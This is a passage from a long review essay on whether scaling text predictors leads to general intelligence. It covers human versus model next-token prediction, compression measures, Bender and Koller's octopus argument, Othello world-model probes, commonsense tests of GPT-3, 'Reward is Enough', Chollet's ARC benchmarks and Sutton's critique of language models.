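At four characters per token instead, GPT-3's loss is 0.62 bits per character. Either way, it was already below Branwen's threshold in 2020, when it still did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The comparison is rough because Shannon's volunteers were reading a biography of Thomas Jefferson in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, while GPT-3's loss is for web text with capitals, punctuation and numbers. It still casts some doubt on the thesis, and it contradicts Branwen's other guess, made in a footnote, that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's.

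A direct test favoured the models even more. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues built a website where people read a web page one token at a time and guessed each next token. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent.

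Models are trained to assign probabilities to possible next tokens, not only to guess the most likely one, so the team also tried to estimate people's perplexity. Because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, participants saw a passage with two candidates for the next token, the true one and one drawn from the smallest GPT-2, and chose one of 11 levels of confidence between 1 and 99 percent. From 1,640 such answers, the team worked out roughly what probability people gave to the true token and found that people did worse than the smallest GPT-2.

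This second result is shakier. The method assumes that everybody has the same probabilities in mind, and it lowers people's scores for poor calibration, which most people have. Odd tokens also put people at a disadvantage. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, the gap in guessing narrowed considerably. Shannon's volunteers, his wife Mary and the engineer Bernard Oliver, may also have been better at the task or more patient. But the larger models' lead on the guessing task is too wide for these problems to explain. An earlier neuroscience study that Shlegeris and colleagues cite also found that GPT-2 did better than people on a podcast transcript, with 36 percent of its guesses correct against 28 percent for the pooled guesses of 50 people.

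The team also traced the figures behind Branwen's footnote. One, a human perplexity of 12, came from a 2017 study in which people rated how human some sentences looked. The study fitted a curve to the ratings for weak models and extrapolated far beyond them. The other, a perplexity of 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, appears in OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement without a source. Branwen's estimate that human-level loss would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute therefore has very little evidence behind it.

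Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a model can predict text better than people and still write worse because the two tasks differ. A writer needs one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor has to spread its probability correctly over all of them. That depends on many things unrelated to coherence, such as a site's house style or how common a surname is. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model may beat people at prediction because it stores more general knowledge, and still be poor at planning.

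Research on reading supports the explanation based on memory. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews studies that use language models to predict how long people's eyes rest on each word. Up to about 2022, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. The relation has since reversed, because newer models assign high probability to words that surprise human readers. The mismatch is large for proper names. A child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while a model trained on 15 trillion words predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which many people don't. Models also have nearly perfect recall of everything earlier in the text, so unlike people, they predict a repeated passage almost with certainty.

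A model can match a person's average loss by making up for weak reasoning with a vast memory. Matching that average therefore doesn't show that a model meets Branwen's full condition, which required it to do as well as a person on every string, including the ones that take reasoning. A test of that condition would have to pick out the difficult passages and score them separately.

### Counting the size of the model

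Solomonoff's theory charges a predictor for the length of its program, and a language model's program includes its parameters. Delétang and colleagues measured compression both ways, on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech. The figures are the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with the program counted |
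|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| Formats made for the purpose (PNG, FLAC) | | 58.5 | 30.3 | |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

(The paper's abstract gives lower figures for the largest model, 43.4 percent for images and 16.4 percent for speech.)

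Although Chinchilla was trained almost entirely on text, it compressed pictures and sound better than formats designed for them. It must have inferred their regularities, such as neighbouring pixels tending to be about equally bright, from the 2,048 bytes it could process at a time. The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images. This is good evidence that large text predictors learn to find many kinds of patterns, but weaker evidence of understanding, because the patterns that help most in a strip of grey pixels are local and simple.

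When the compressed size included the model's parameters, Chinchilla turned one gigabyte of data into 140 gigabytes. A network with 3.2 million parameters did much better on this measure. Delétang and colleagues concluded that each amount of data has a best model size, beyond which a larger model increases the combined size of the parameters and the compressed data.

The size of the parameters is fixed, however, so it matters less as the data grow. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) tested Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on news articles published after the models' release. Without counting parameters, the 600-million-parameter version needed 0.80 bits per byte, compared with 2.47 for the standard program zstd. With the parameters counted, he estimated that the model would need about 2.9 gigabytes of news to compress the data better than zstd.

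The same sum for GPT-3 starts with its 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its 300 billion training tokens come to about 1,200 gigabytes of text, which its predictions could compress to about 94, for a total of about 440. At the rate it achieves on Wikipedia, gzip, which mainly looks for repeated strings, would compress the same text to roughly 390 gigabytes. By this accounting, what GPT-3 learned gave it no advantage over gzip.

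Greene also describes a fairer way to count, called prequential coding. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes a piece of text with the current network, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on that piece in exactly the same way. The sender never has to send the parameters, so the total compressed size is the sum of the losses over all of training, plus a short program. For GPT-3 that would be somewhat more than 94 gigabytes, since its early predictions were worse, but still far less than gzip's total.

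In September 2026, Tommy He used this method to take second place on a compression benchmark that Mahoney has run for some 20 years. His Transformer, described in *tufazip* (2026), has 163 million parameters and trains on the text as it compresses it. It reduced a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.4 million, or 0.84 bits per byte, counting the decoder and all stored parameters.

### Compression and test scores

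*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) responds to the objection that a zip program compresses text without understanding it. The paper argues that all compression reflects some sensitivity to structure, even if only to repeated strings of letters, but that the amount of compression doesn't settle what the compressor has understood. It distinguishes an astronomer's summary of the heavens from a stenographer's shorthand by how much each lets its user predict.

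Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared how well 31 openly available models from many organisations compress text with how well they perform on other tasks. They collected recent text that the models were unlikely to have trained on: web pages for general knowledge, Python code from the programming site GitHub, and mathematics papers. They measured each model's loss on this text in bits per character, without counting its parameters, and compared it with the model's average score on 12 tests in the same three areas.

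The points fell close to a straight line. The correlation between loss and score was about −0.95 within each area and −0.93 overall, where −1 would mean that scores rose in a perfect straight line as loss fell. On average, a model's score was about 3 percentage points from the line. Models with unusual architectures fitted the line as well as ordinary Transformers, so the relation isn't peculiar to one design.

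This is the best support the compression argument has from real, imperfect models, although Huang and colleagues go too far in calling the relation a universal principle. They tested only well-trained base models, on passages of at most 1,900 tokens. They also left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit, because those models scored above the line and their training data seemed to include some of the test questions. Excluding them was reasonable, but their results show that scores can rise without a matching gain in compression. And since larger models trained on more text tend to do better at everything, a correlation can't show that better compression raised the scores.

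The correlation also depended on the kind of text. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on ordinary web pages, or general-knowledge scores with loss on code. For MMLU, a set of exam questions, it strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93 when they measured loss on textbooks instead of web pages. If compression measured one general intelligence, the choice of text should matter much less.

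## The objection that text alone cannot teach meaning or reasoning

The compression argument assumes that a good enough predictor of text would have to understand it. Some linguists reply that skill at prediction makes no difference, because the meaning isn't in the text. The best-known statement of this view is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). *Climbing towards NLU* appeared in July 2020, a few weeks after the GPT-3 paper, but discusses older models such as GPT-2.

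### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as ink on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a signer's hands. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, and write it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent a speaker uses e to convey. Understanding means working out i from e. The conventional meaning of the words helps but is not enough, so a listener also relies on the situation and on guesses about the speaker's state of mind. For example, a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon" wants them to tuck a hand inside their coat, which they could not learn from a dictionary entry for Napoleon.

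Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and the communicative intents behind them. A language model's training text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". This objection would still apply to a model that made no mistakes.

Bender and Koller's thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well, but then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to,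 so it sends something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she reads an intention into the words. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would be found out at this point.

Bender and Koller intend the octopus story to prove that the octopus's use of language must eventually diverge from that of someone who can connect words to things. They argue that more eavesdropping wouldn't help because people always have new things to say. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs, or with records of whether a conversation achieved its purpose, and they don't claim that machines can never understand.

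The bear example is a poor test of this because, as they acknowledge, inventing a weapon also takes reasoning and creativity. So they add a narrower case, in which a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program's inputs and outputs, and is then asked to run a program. They think the request is absurd, and take this to show that the model hasn't learned what Java code means, since anyone who knows that can run it.

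They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who watch German television don't pick up German, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when a person in the room spoke the language but not when they heard a recording. These findings are good evidence about children but weak evidence about a language model trained on hundreds of billions of words.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, is mostly about the costs and harms of large models, but its title gave the position its slogan. The paper describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to how they combined in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". On this view, the reader supplies any coherence, as A did with the octopus's messages.

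### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus test assumes, without proving it, that reference determines meaning. "Justice" has a meaning but doesn't refer to any object, and "perpetual motion machine" has one even though no such machine can exist. Even "postage stamp" is hard to define by its referents. A country could issue stamps made of glass or larger than a house, and people would still recognise them as stamps because somebody pays for one and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts, as "postage stamp" is related to payment, letters and delivery.

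Text can teach such relations because people's concepts produced the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon, which is possible because gravity affects how the moon moves. They cite experiments in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour (which colours lie close to which), and others in which models needed only a few examples to match their words to real colours or directions. If that holds generally, the octopus may be closer to being able to identify a coconut than the story implies. Somebody would have to show it a few objects, and the relations it had already learned from text would help it identify others.

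They concede that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including what one looks like, and that the richest understanding may require experience of acting in the world. Bender and Koller had already accepted that models learn "some reflection of meaning". The two sides therefore disagree less about what models learn than about whether to call it meaning.

### When assertions are enough

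One reply to the Java example is that real code contains tests. A programmer who writes `x = 3; assert x == 3` states that two expressions have the same value, and since most published tests pass, a learner could gradually work out what the code does. Bender and Koller accept this but say that such tests amount to partial grounding, and that the learner must already know how to interpret them.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the dispute mathematically. Its learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, any finite number of times. The learner must then give each expression a representation that lets a second program determine, without further queries, whether two expressions are equal in any context.

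A learner can give equal expressions the same representation when every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic. For each expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it reaches the first one equal to the expression, and uses that string's position in the list as the representation. "2+2" and "4" then get the same number.

It can be impossible when values depend on context. Their counterexample is a family of programs like this:

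```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each program has its own number in place of n. M has the same value in every program, but the learner doesn't know that value, and it may be infinite. Suppose the learner has asked whether `leq()` equals `True` for various n up to 1,000, and the answer was always yes. M could still be infinite or 1,001, and the next program would give a different result in each case. No finite number of questions can rule out every such possibility.

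Merrill and colleagues read this as support for the sceptics and expect natural language to be harder still, though they prove nothing about it. The result seems weaker than that, because their definition allows no errors. Also, if n has an upper limit, a learner can find where the answers change by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. More importantly, someone who could run the programs, but only finitely many of them in advance, would have the same problem of finite evidence about an unbounded case. Experience of the world wouldn't remove that problem, because it is finite too.

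### A game board inside a text predictor

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model trained to predict text reconstructs what the text describes. They used the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap opposing discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A transcript lists only the squares played, such as C4 or H6. It doesn't show the colours of the discs on the board, which determine which moves are legal.

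"Emergent World Representations" (Li et al., 2022) describes an eight-layer Transformer trained to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, without being told the rules or that there was a board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because a model trained without any games that opened on one of the four possible first squares, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent on the full range of games.

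The researchers looked for the board by training probes, small classifiers that predict from the network's internal activations whether each square is black, white or empty. Simple linear probes were wrong more than 20 percent of the time. Slightly more complex probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time on the trained network and about a quarter of the time on an untrained one, so training had put the information there.

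A network might store the board without using it, so Li and colleagues also altered the activations until the probe's output showed one square changed, then checked whether the predicted moves fitted the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked equally well for positions that can't arise in legal play. This is strong evidence because the network was using a board that appears nowhere in its training data.

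Later work strengthened the finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes can recover the board after all, if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move rather than whether it is black. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board.

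Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) raised the most serious doubt in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, pointing out that predicting legal moves is poor evidence of a world model because many positions allow the same next move. In a game where players drop discs into columns 1,000 rows high, a program that picks a column at random would make a legal move in over 99 percent of positions without keeping track of the board.

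They set two harder tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should recognise continuations that are legal in only one. They applied the tests to two Othello networks from the earlier study and to new networks trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan:

| Training data | Same position treated alike | Differences recognised |
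|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 27% |
| Othello, random legal moves | 98% | 100% |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 10% | 20% |
| Manhattan, shortest routes with simulated traffic | 5% | 24% |
| Manhattan, random routes | 50% | 100% |

All three Manhattan networks gave legal turns nearly 100 percent of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the networks' directions, it contained physically impossible streets. The network trained on shortest routes produced valid directions 99 percent of the time, but the defect reduced this to about two-thirds when the team forced a detour at one turn in a hundred.

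The Othello result holds for the network trained on random moves but not for the one trained on games between experts. This is a difficulty for the scaling argument because people write with a purpose, so their text is more like expert play than random moves. The championship network also had far fewer games to learn from, so the Othello comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The Manhattan results suggest that variety matters more, because the routes generated with simulated traffic provided more than ten times as much text as the plain shortest routes but barely helped.

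Even a network that represents the board internally may not rely fully on that representation. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) counts the Othello network as having a world model but notes that it also uses brittle rules of thumb. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) finds that Othello models generalise from new data according to which next moves are legal, which captures less than the full board position. These experiments still refute the general claim that a predictor can learn only surface patterns. They don't address communicative intent, because random moves carry no intent.

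### What became of the test prompts

Bender and Koller tried two prompts on GPT-2 in December 2019. In one, a man chased by a bear asks a survivalist what to do with some sticks. The five completions included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. GPT-2 continued the other prompt, "Three plus five equals", with seven, six, ten and five, and once without a number. They wrote that the addition problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

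That prediction was already wrong when the paper appeared. GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers. Today's chatbots also respond sensibly to the bear example, but this is weaker evidence because the web is full of advice about bears and companies train chatbots on much more than next-token prediction.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3's reasoning about everyday situations. OpenAI refused them access to the model, so an acquaintance with access ran their prompts in August 2020. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 results from about 80 prompts, nearly all run at two settings. Most of the prompts are short stories for GPT-3 to continue, on topics such as spoiled drinks, soup without a spoon and furniture that won't fit through a door. Marcus and Davis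 counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. In one failure, somebody with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." Their MIT Technology Review article on the results, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, had a subtitle about the system's "poor grasp of reality".

Critics objected that the prompts were selected, and Marcus and Davis acknowledge this. They first tried their ideas on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt it handled reasonably, without keeping a record. They call the totals "essentially meaningless". The failures are real, but they don't show how often GPT-3 failed.

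The prompt's wording is also a problem, because a person who absentmindedly pours something into a drink, sniffs it and can't smell anything is usually in a story about poisoning. In one run, GPT-3 added a moral about knowing what you drink. On Reynolds and McDonell's view of prompts, GPT-3 was continuing the kind of story it had been given and may have had no mistaken belief about grape juice. Its answers also changed with the settings. When asked how to get a wide table through a doorway, it suggested sawing the door in half at one setting and taking the table apart at the other.

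In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander reran six of the failed prompts on a newer GPT-3 and got four right answers, one doubtful and one wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but never decline, which is correct. They reran the whole set:

| Year | Results | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
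| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The newer model's answers were less bizarre and more on topic, but they scored hardly any better on their strict scale. It also got an arithmetic problem about frogs on a log wrong, though the older model had solved it. With 80 prompts and one answer to each, a five-point difference is too small to mean much. The grading was also uneven. For example, one answer about soup failed only because it suggested asking for a fork if there were no spoons.

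Published prompts may also stop being a fair test. *is open ai cooking the books on gpt 3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, reported that GPT-3 had once responded with nonsense to a question about a meaningless correlation but now gave the same sensible answer every time. The post raised the suspicion that somebody was patching answers by hand.

Now that AI systems have found mathematical proofs, it is no longer plausible that these failures reflect a lasting inability to reason. But those systems had training beyond text prediction, so their proofs don't refute the claim that text alone cannot teach reasoning.

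### What a test score can't settle

Bender and Koller make an empirical claim, that a system trained only on form will eventually fail where a person who understands would succeed. They also make a claim about what the word "meaning" covers, which no system's performance could refute. They discuss, for example, programs that had begun to translate between two languages after training on separate texts in each, with no matched translations. If these programs became as accurate as those trained on matched translations, they write, this would seem to contradict their thesis, but the conclusion might be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That reasoning is consistent, but anyone who applied it to every task would no longer be predicting what such systems can't do.

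Not everyone accepts that referring to something requires personal contact with it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that people can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived them, because they belong to a community that uses those names. A model trained on the community's writing might gain the ability to refer in the same way. The same survey reports a 2022 poll in which about half of language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

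The sceptics have not changed their minds. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call language models "synthetic text extruding machines". Marcus argued in a June 2025 essay that language models fail to form robust models of the world, citing chatbots that can recite the rules of chess but still make illegal moves. His version of the objection has the advantage that it can be tested on better models.

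## The view that the right algorithms must come first

Bender and Koller asked whether text could teach meaning, but reinforcement learning researchers tended to worry instead that GPT-3 lacked most of the abilities of an intelligent agent. It remembered nothing beyond its 2,048 tokens, never explored and never acted to achieve a goal. According to the weak scaling hypothesis, researchers must first invent good methods for memory, planning, exploration and learning from reward, and scaling up those methods will then lead to general intelligence.

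### What DeepMind believed

*The Scaling Hypothesis* attributes this view to DeepMind. According to Branwen, the company expected to replicate the mammalian brain module by module, inventing and tuning each piece before assembling them. Compute mattered because the modules would be huge. On this view, human language and logic were minor additions to a design that rats already have, so a system as capable as a rat would be most of the way to one as capable as a person. Branwen guessed that the programme would take another decade or two.

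His example was Agent57, which in March 2020 became the first program to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark. Its designers had added parts one after another to an earlier Atari player: a short-term memory, a bonus for reaching situations unlike those it had already seen, and a controller that chose when to explore and when to play for points.

Branwen was writing as an outsider, and he admits in a footnote that he mainly means Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. He was unsure about Shane Legg, another co-founder, and elsewhere in the essay he lists Legg among the few people who had foreseen how far large networks would go. Hassabis had set out his position in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), written with three colleagues. They looked to the brain for new algorithms and named planning, efficient learning and transfer between tasks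 as gaps. But they wrote that biological plausibility was a guide and not a strict requirement, which is much looser than replicating the brain piece by piece.

Others at the company disagreed with the modular picture more openly. David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo project, argued in 2021 that one simple objective could produce all the abilities of intelligence. In May 2022 the research director Nando de Freitas wrote on Twitter that it was "all about scale now". Branwen's account therefore describes Hassabis's view fairly well but is a poor description of DeepMind as a whole.

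### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent". An older idea, which McGill University (2022) course slides call the reward hypothesis, is that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number. The paper goes further and claims that pursuing such a goal in a rich enough environment would produce perception, memory, language and other abilities.

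"Reward is enough" gives the example of a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. To do well, the robot must tell clean plates from dirty ones, handle them, remember where things go and understand enough conversation to predict the next mess. It would also benefit from persuading children to make less mess. Nobody has to specify these abilities separately, because a robot without them would earn less reward.

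Other slides from McGill University, where Precup teaches, describe the practice that the paper opposed. Researchers had given each ability its own objective, such as object recognition for perception and next-word prediction for language. This brought great progress in specialised areas but made the separate abilities hard to combine. GPT-3 doesn't fit this account well, since next-word prediction had also given it some translation, arithmetic and general knowledge.

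Silver and his co-authors had a more basic reason to doubt that prediction was enough, which is that predicting what is likely to come next doesn't tell an agent which action to choose. Imitating people does provide actions, and they allowed that, with enough human data, it might reproduce all human abilities. But they expected a system trained this way to be limited by behaviour already in the data, and to struggle with goals and environments that people have never dealt with. They suggested that a large record of squirrels gathering nuts would probably not show anyone how to build a nut-harvesting machine.

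"Reward is enough" doesn't explain how to build the agent. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, Sutton was asked why the paper had so little about internal models of the world. He answered that it was about the problem, not methods for solving it, and that an agent needs a model to get reward. This leaves open how much invention is still required. A reader could accept the whole paper and still hold the weak scaling hypothesis, or think that one existing learning method would suffice at a large enough scale.

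Critics objected to that generality. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the argument "so vague as to be almost meaningless" because it mostly consisted of pointing out that known solutions were consistent with reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argued that animals and safe machines have to balance conflicting objectives, and objected to compressing these into one number. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argued that completing patterns can explain everything that reward can, since a predictor can simulate a reward maximiser. If both theories can accommodate any behaviour, observing intelligent behaviour can't decide between them. The useful disagreement is about which kind of training produces intelligent behaviour with the compute and data that people have.

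### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

Six months before GPT-3, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made a separate argument for new algorithms. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he complained that the field kept measuring skill when it meant to measure intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, so their skill is good evidence of a general ability to learn. The same inference fails for a machine, because its developers can give it skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data.

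Chollet illustrates this with a program that stores situations in a table with a suitable action for each, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With enough examples, the program would master any video game, but it would be useless in a situation unlike those in the table, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change that. He thought that the deep learning systems of 2019 generalised in much the same way, though he allowed that later ones might do better.

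He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Leaving out his weights for the importance of each task and for different courses of training, the formula has this form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knows about the task at the start, and experience is the relevant information it gains from practice. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test situations go beyond what the practice covered. If two systems reach the same skill at equally unfamiliar tasks, the one that needed a tenth as much knowledge and practice in total scores ten times as high.

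By this standard, GPT-3's trivia scores are weak evidence of its intelligence, because its training text was full of trivia. But in the formula, only the information that helps with a given task counts against the model, not all 300 billion training tokens. That information is very hard to measure for a model trained on the web. Chollet's practical answer was to design a test on which web text should help as little as possible.

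The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1) consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right within three tries. One puzzle might require completing a symmetrical pattern, another extending a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The rules rely only on what Chollet took to be innate human knowledge about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. ARC had 400 training puzzles and 600 evaluation puzzles, 200 of them secret. Three people with high IQs, working separately, solved every puzzle between them. Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach ARC.

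Branwen, too, suggested that something like ARC might capture the flexible abilities that the standard tests of GPT-3 missed.

### Language models on ARC

GPT-3 scored 0 percent. In a 2020 competition, a program that searched through combinations of handwritten grid operations solved about a fifth of the puzzles. In 2024, after four years of much larger models, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 5 percent, according to the foundation that now runs the tests. In December of that year, an early version of o3, one of OpenAI's reward-trained reasoning models, scored above 75 percent.

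| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Early o3 | December 2024 | 75.7%; 87.5% with 172 times the compute |
| ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles | Best competition entry | 2025 | 24.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry | December 2026 | 91.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with interactive games | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7%; 99.9% with its reasoning kept |

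The two competition results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The winning 2026 system, by Yi-Chia Chen, can run offline, so it couldn't call a big company's model.

The first two rows are the best evidence that enlarging predictors was not enough for this kind of task, even allowing for the difficulty language models have with grids written as text. The third row only partly supports the weak hypothesis. A new ingredient did make the difference, but it was a fairly simple form of training added to a large predictor, very different from the solution Chollet had sketched. He thought a general system should have basic knowledge of objects and numbers hard-coded, and he imagined a solver that would write small programs in a language designed for grid puzzles.

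ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closest to testing what was missing according to the weak hypothesis. It puts the solver into small games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures a solver's efficiency by comparing the number of moves it needs in a game it has never seen with the number people need. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and made up its own shorthand to track the state, which is close to the special-purpose language Chollet had wanted programmers to supply.

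Astra's score depended heavily on its memory. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. At its highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7 percent this way, and 98.6 percent when the software preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI had reported the same effect with an older model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). So the advocates of new algorithms were right that a predictor needs a working memory, but two software settings were enough to provide a useful one.

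It is less clear whether Astra's result counts as intelligence in Chollet's original sense. Counting moves within a game leaves out what the model learned beforehand, and a developer can generate any number of similar practice games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency more than a thousandfold. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a system at the efficient end, a small Transformer trained from scratch on about a thousand puzzles and no web text. It solved 44 percent of the public evaluation puzzles but scored only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers ARC still unsolved as a test of learning from little data.

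*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also objects that the definition is too narrow and may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet offered it only as a useful target, not as the one true definition. His scepticism about deep learning has proved a poor forecast. But his distinction between having a skill and acquiring one quickly is still sound, and the scores in the table don't refute it.

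### Predictors and agents

The two camps also expected different kinds of AI. Scaling up text prediction seemed to lead to a system that answers when asked and otherwise does nothing, sometimes called a tool AI. Training on reward leads to an agent, which acts on its surroundings to achieve a result. Sutton tied intelligence to goals almost by definition. He told Hanson that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and that cats have plenty of it.

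Branwen didn't expect the difference to last. People write about plans and carry them out in writing, so a model that predicts their text well can also continue the text of someone pursuing a goal. If its output controls a browser or a robot, the plan can be carried out. He points to SayCan, a Google system from 2022 in which a language model chose the steps for a robot told to fetch a can of Coke. Within weeks of GPT-3's release to outside developers in 2020, people were using it to control web browsers.

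janus thought that this ran two things together. Describing GPT-3 as an agent that only cares about playing roles is, on janus's view, like describing physics as an agent that only cares about obeying its own laws. A character in the text may want something without the predictor wanting anything. Branwen replied that treating a system as if it had goals is often the simplest way to predict it, even for a river running downhill. Their disagreement has practical consequences. With a reward-trained agent, the danger lies mainly in a badly chosen reward. With a predictor, it also depends on which character a prompt brings out.

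Both camps' plans included prediction and learning from reward. Branwen's giant predictor was to be part of an agent that learns from reward, and Sutton's agent needs a predictive model of its world. They disagreed about which comes first and which contributes more to intelligence. LeCun compared intelligence to a cake in which learning from reward is only the cherry, while Silver and Sutton see reward as the purpose that the rest of learning serves.

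### Sutton on language models

In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people who enlarge language models had misread *The Bitter Lesson*. He granted that language models use enormous amounts of computation, but said they are also a way of putting in human knowledge, which the essay had warned against. He expected the approach to run out of human data and lose to systems that learn from their own experience.

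Sutton's deeper objection was that a language model predicts what a person would say rather than what will happen. He argued that it has no goal that affects the world, so nothing that happens afterwards can show that its prediction was wrong, and that it doesn't learn while in use. Patel suggested starting with a language model and then training it on reward. Sutton answered that researchers had always been able to start from human knowledge in principle, but in practice they became attached to it and neglected the methods that scale.

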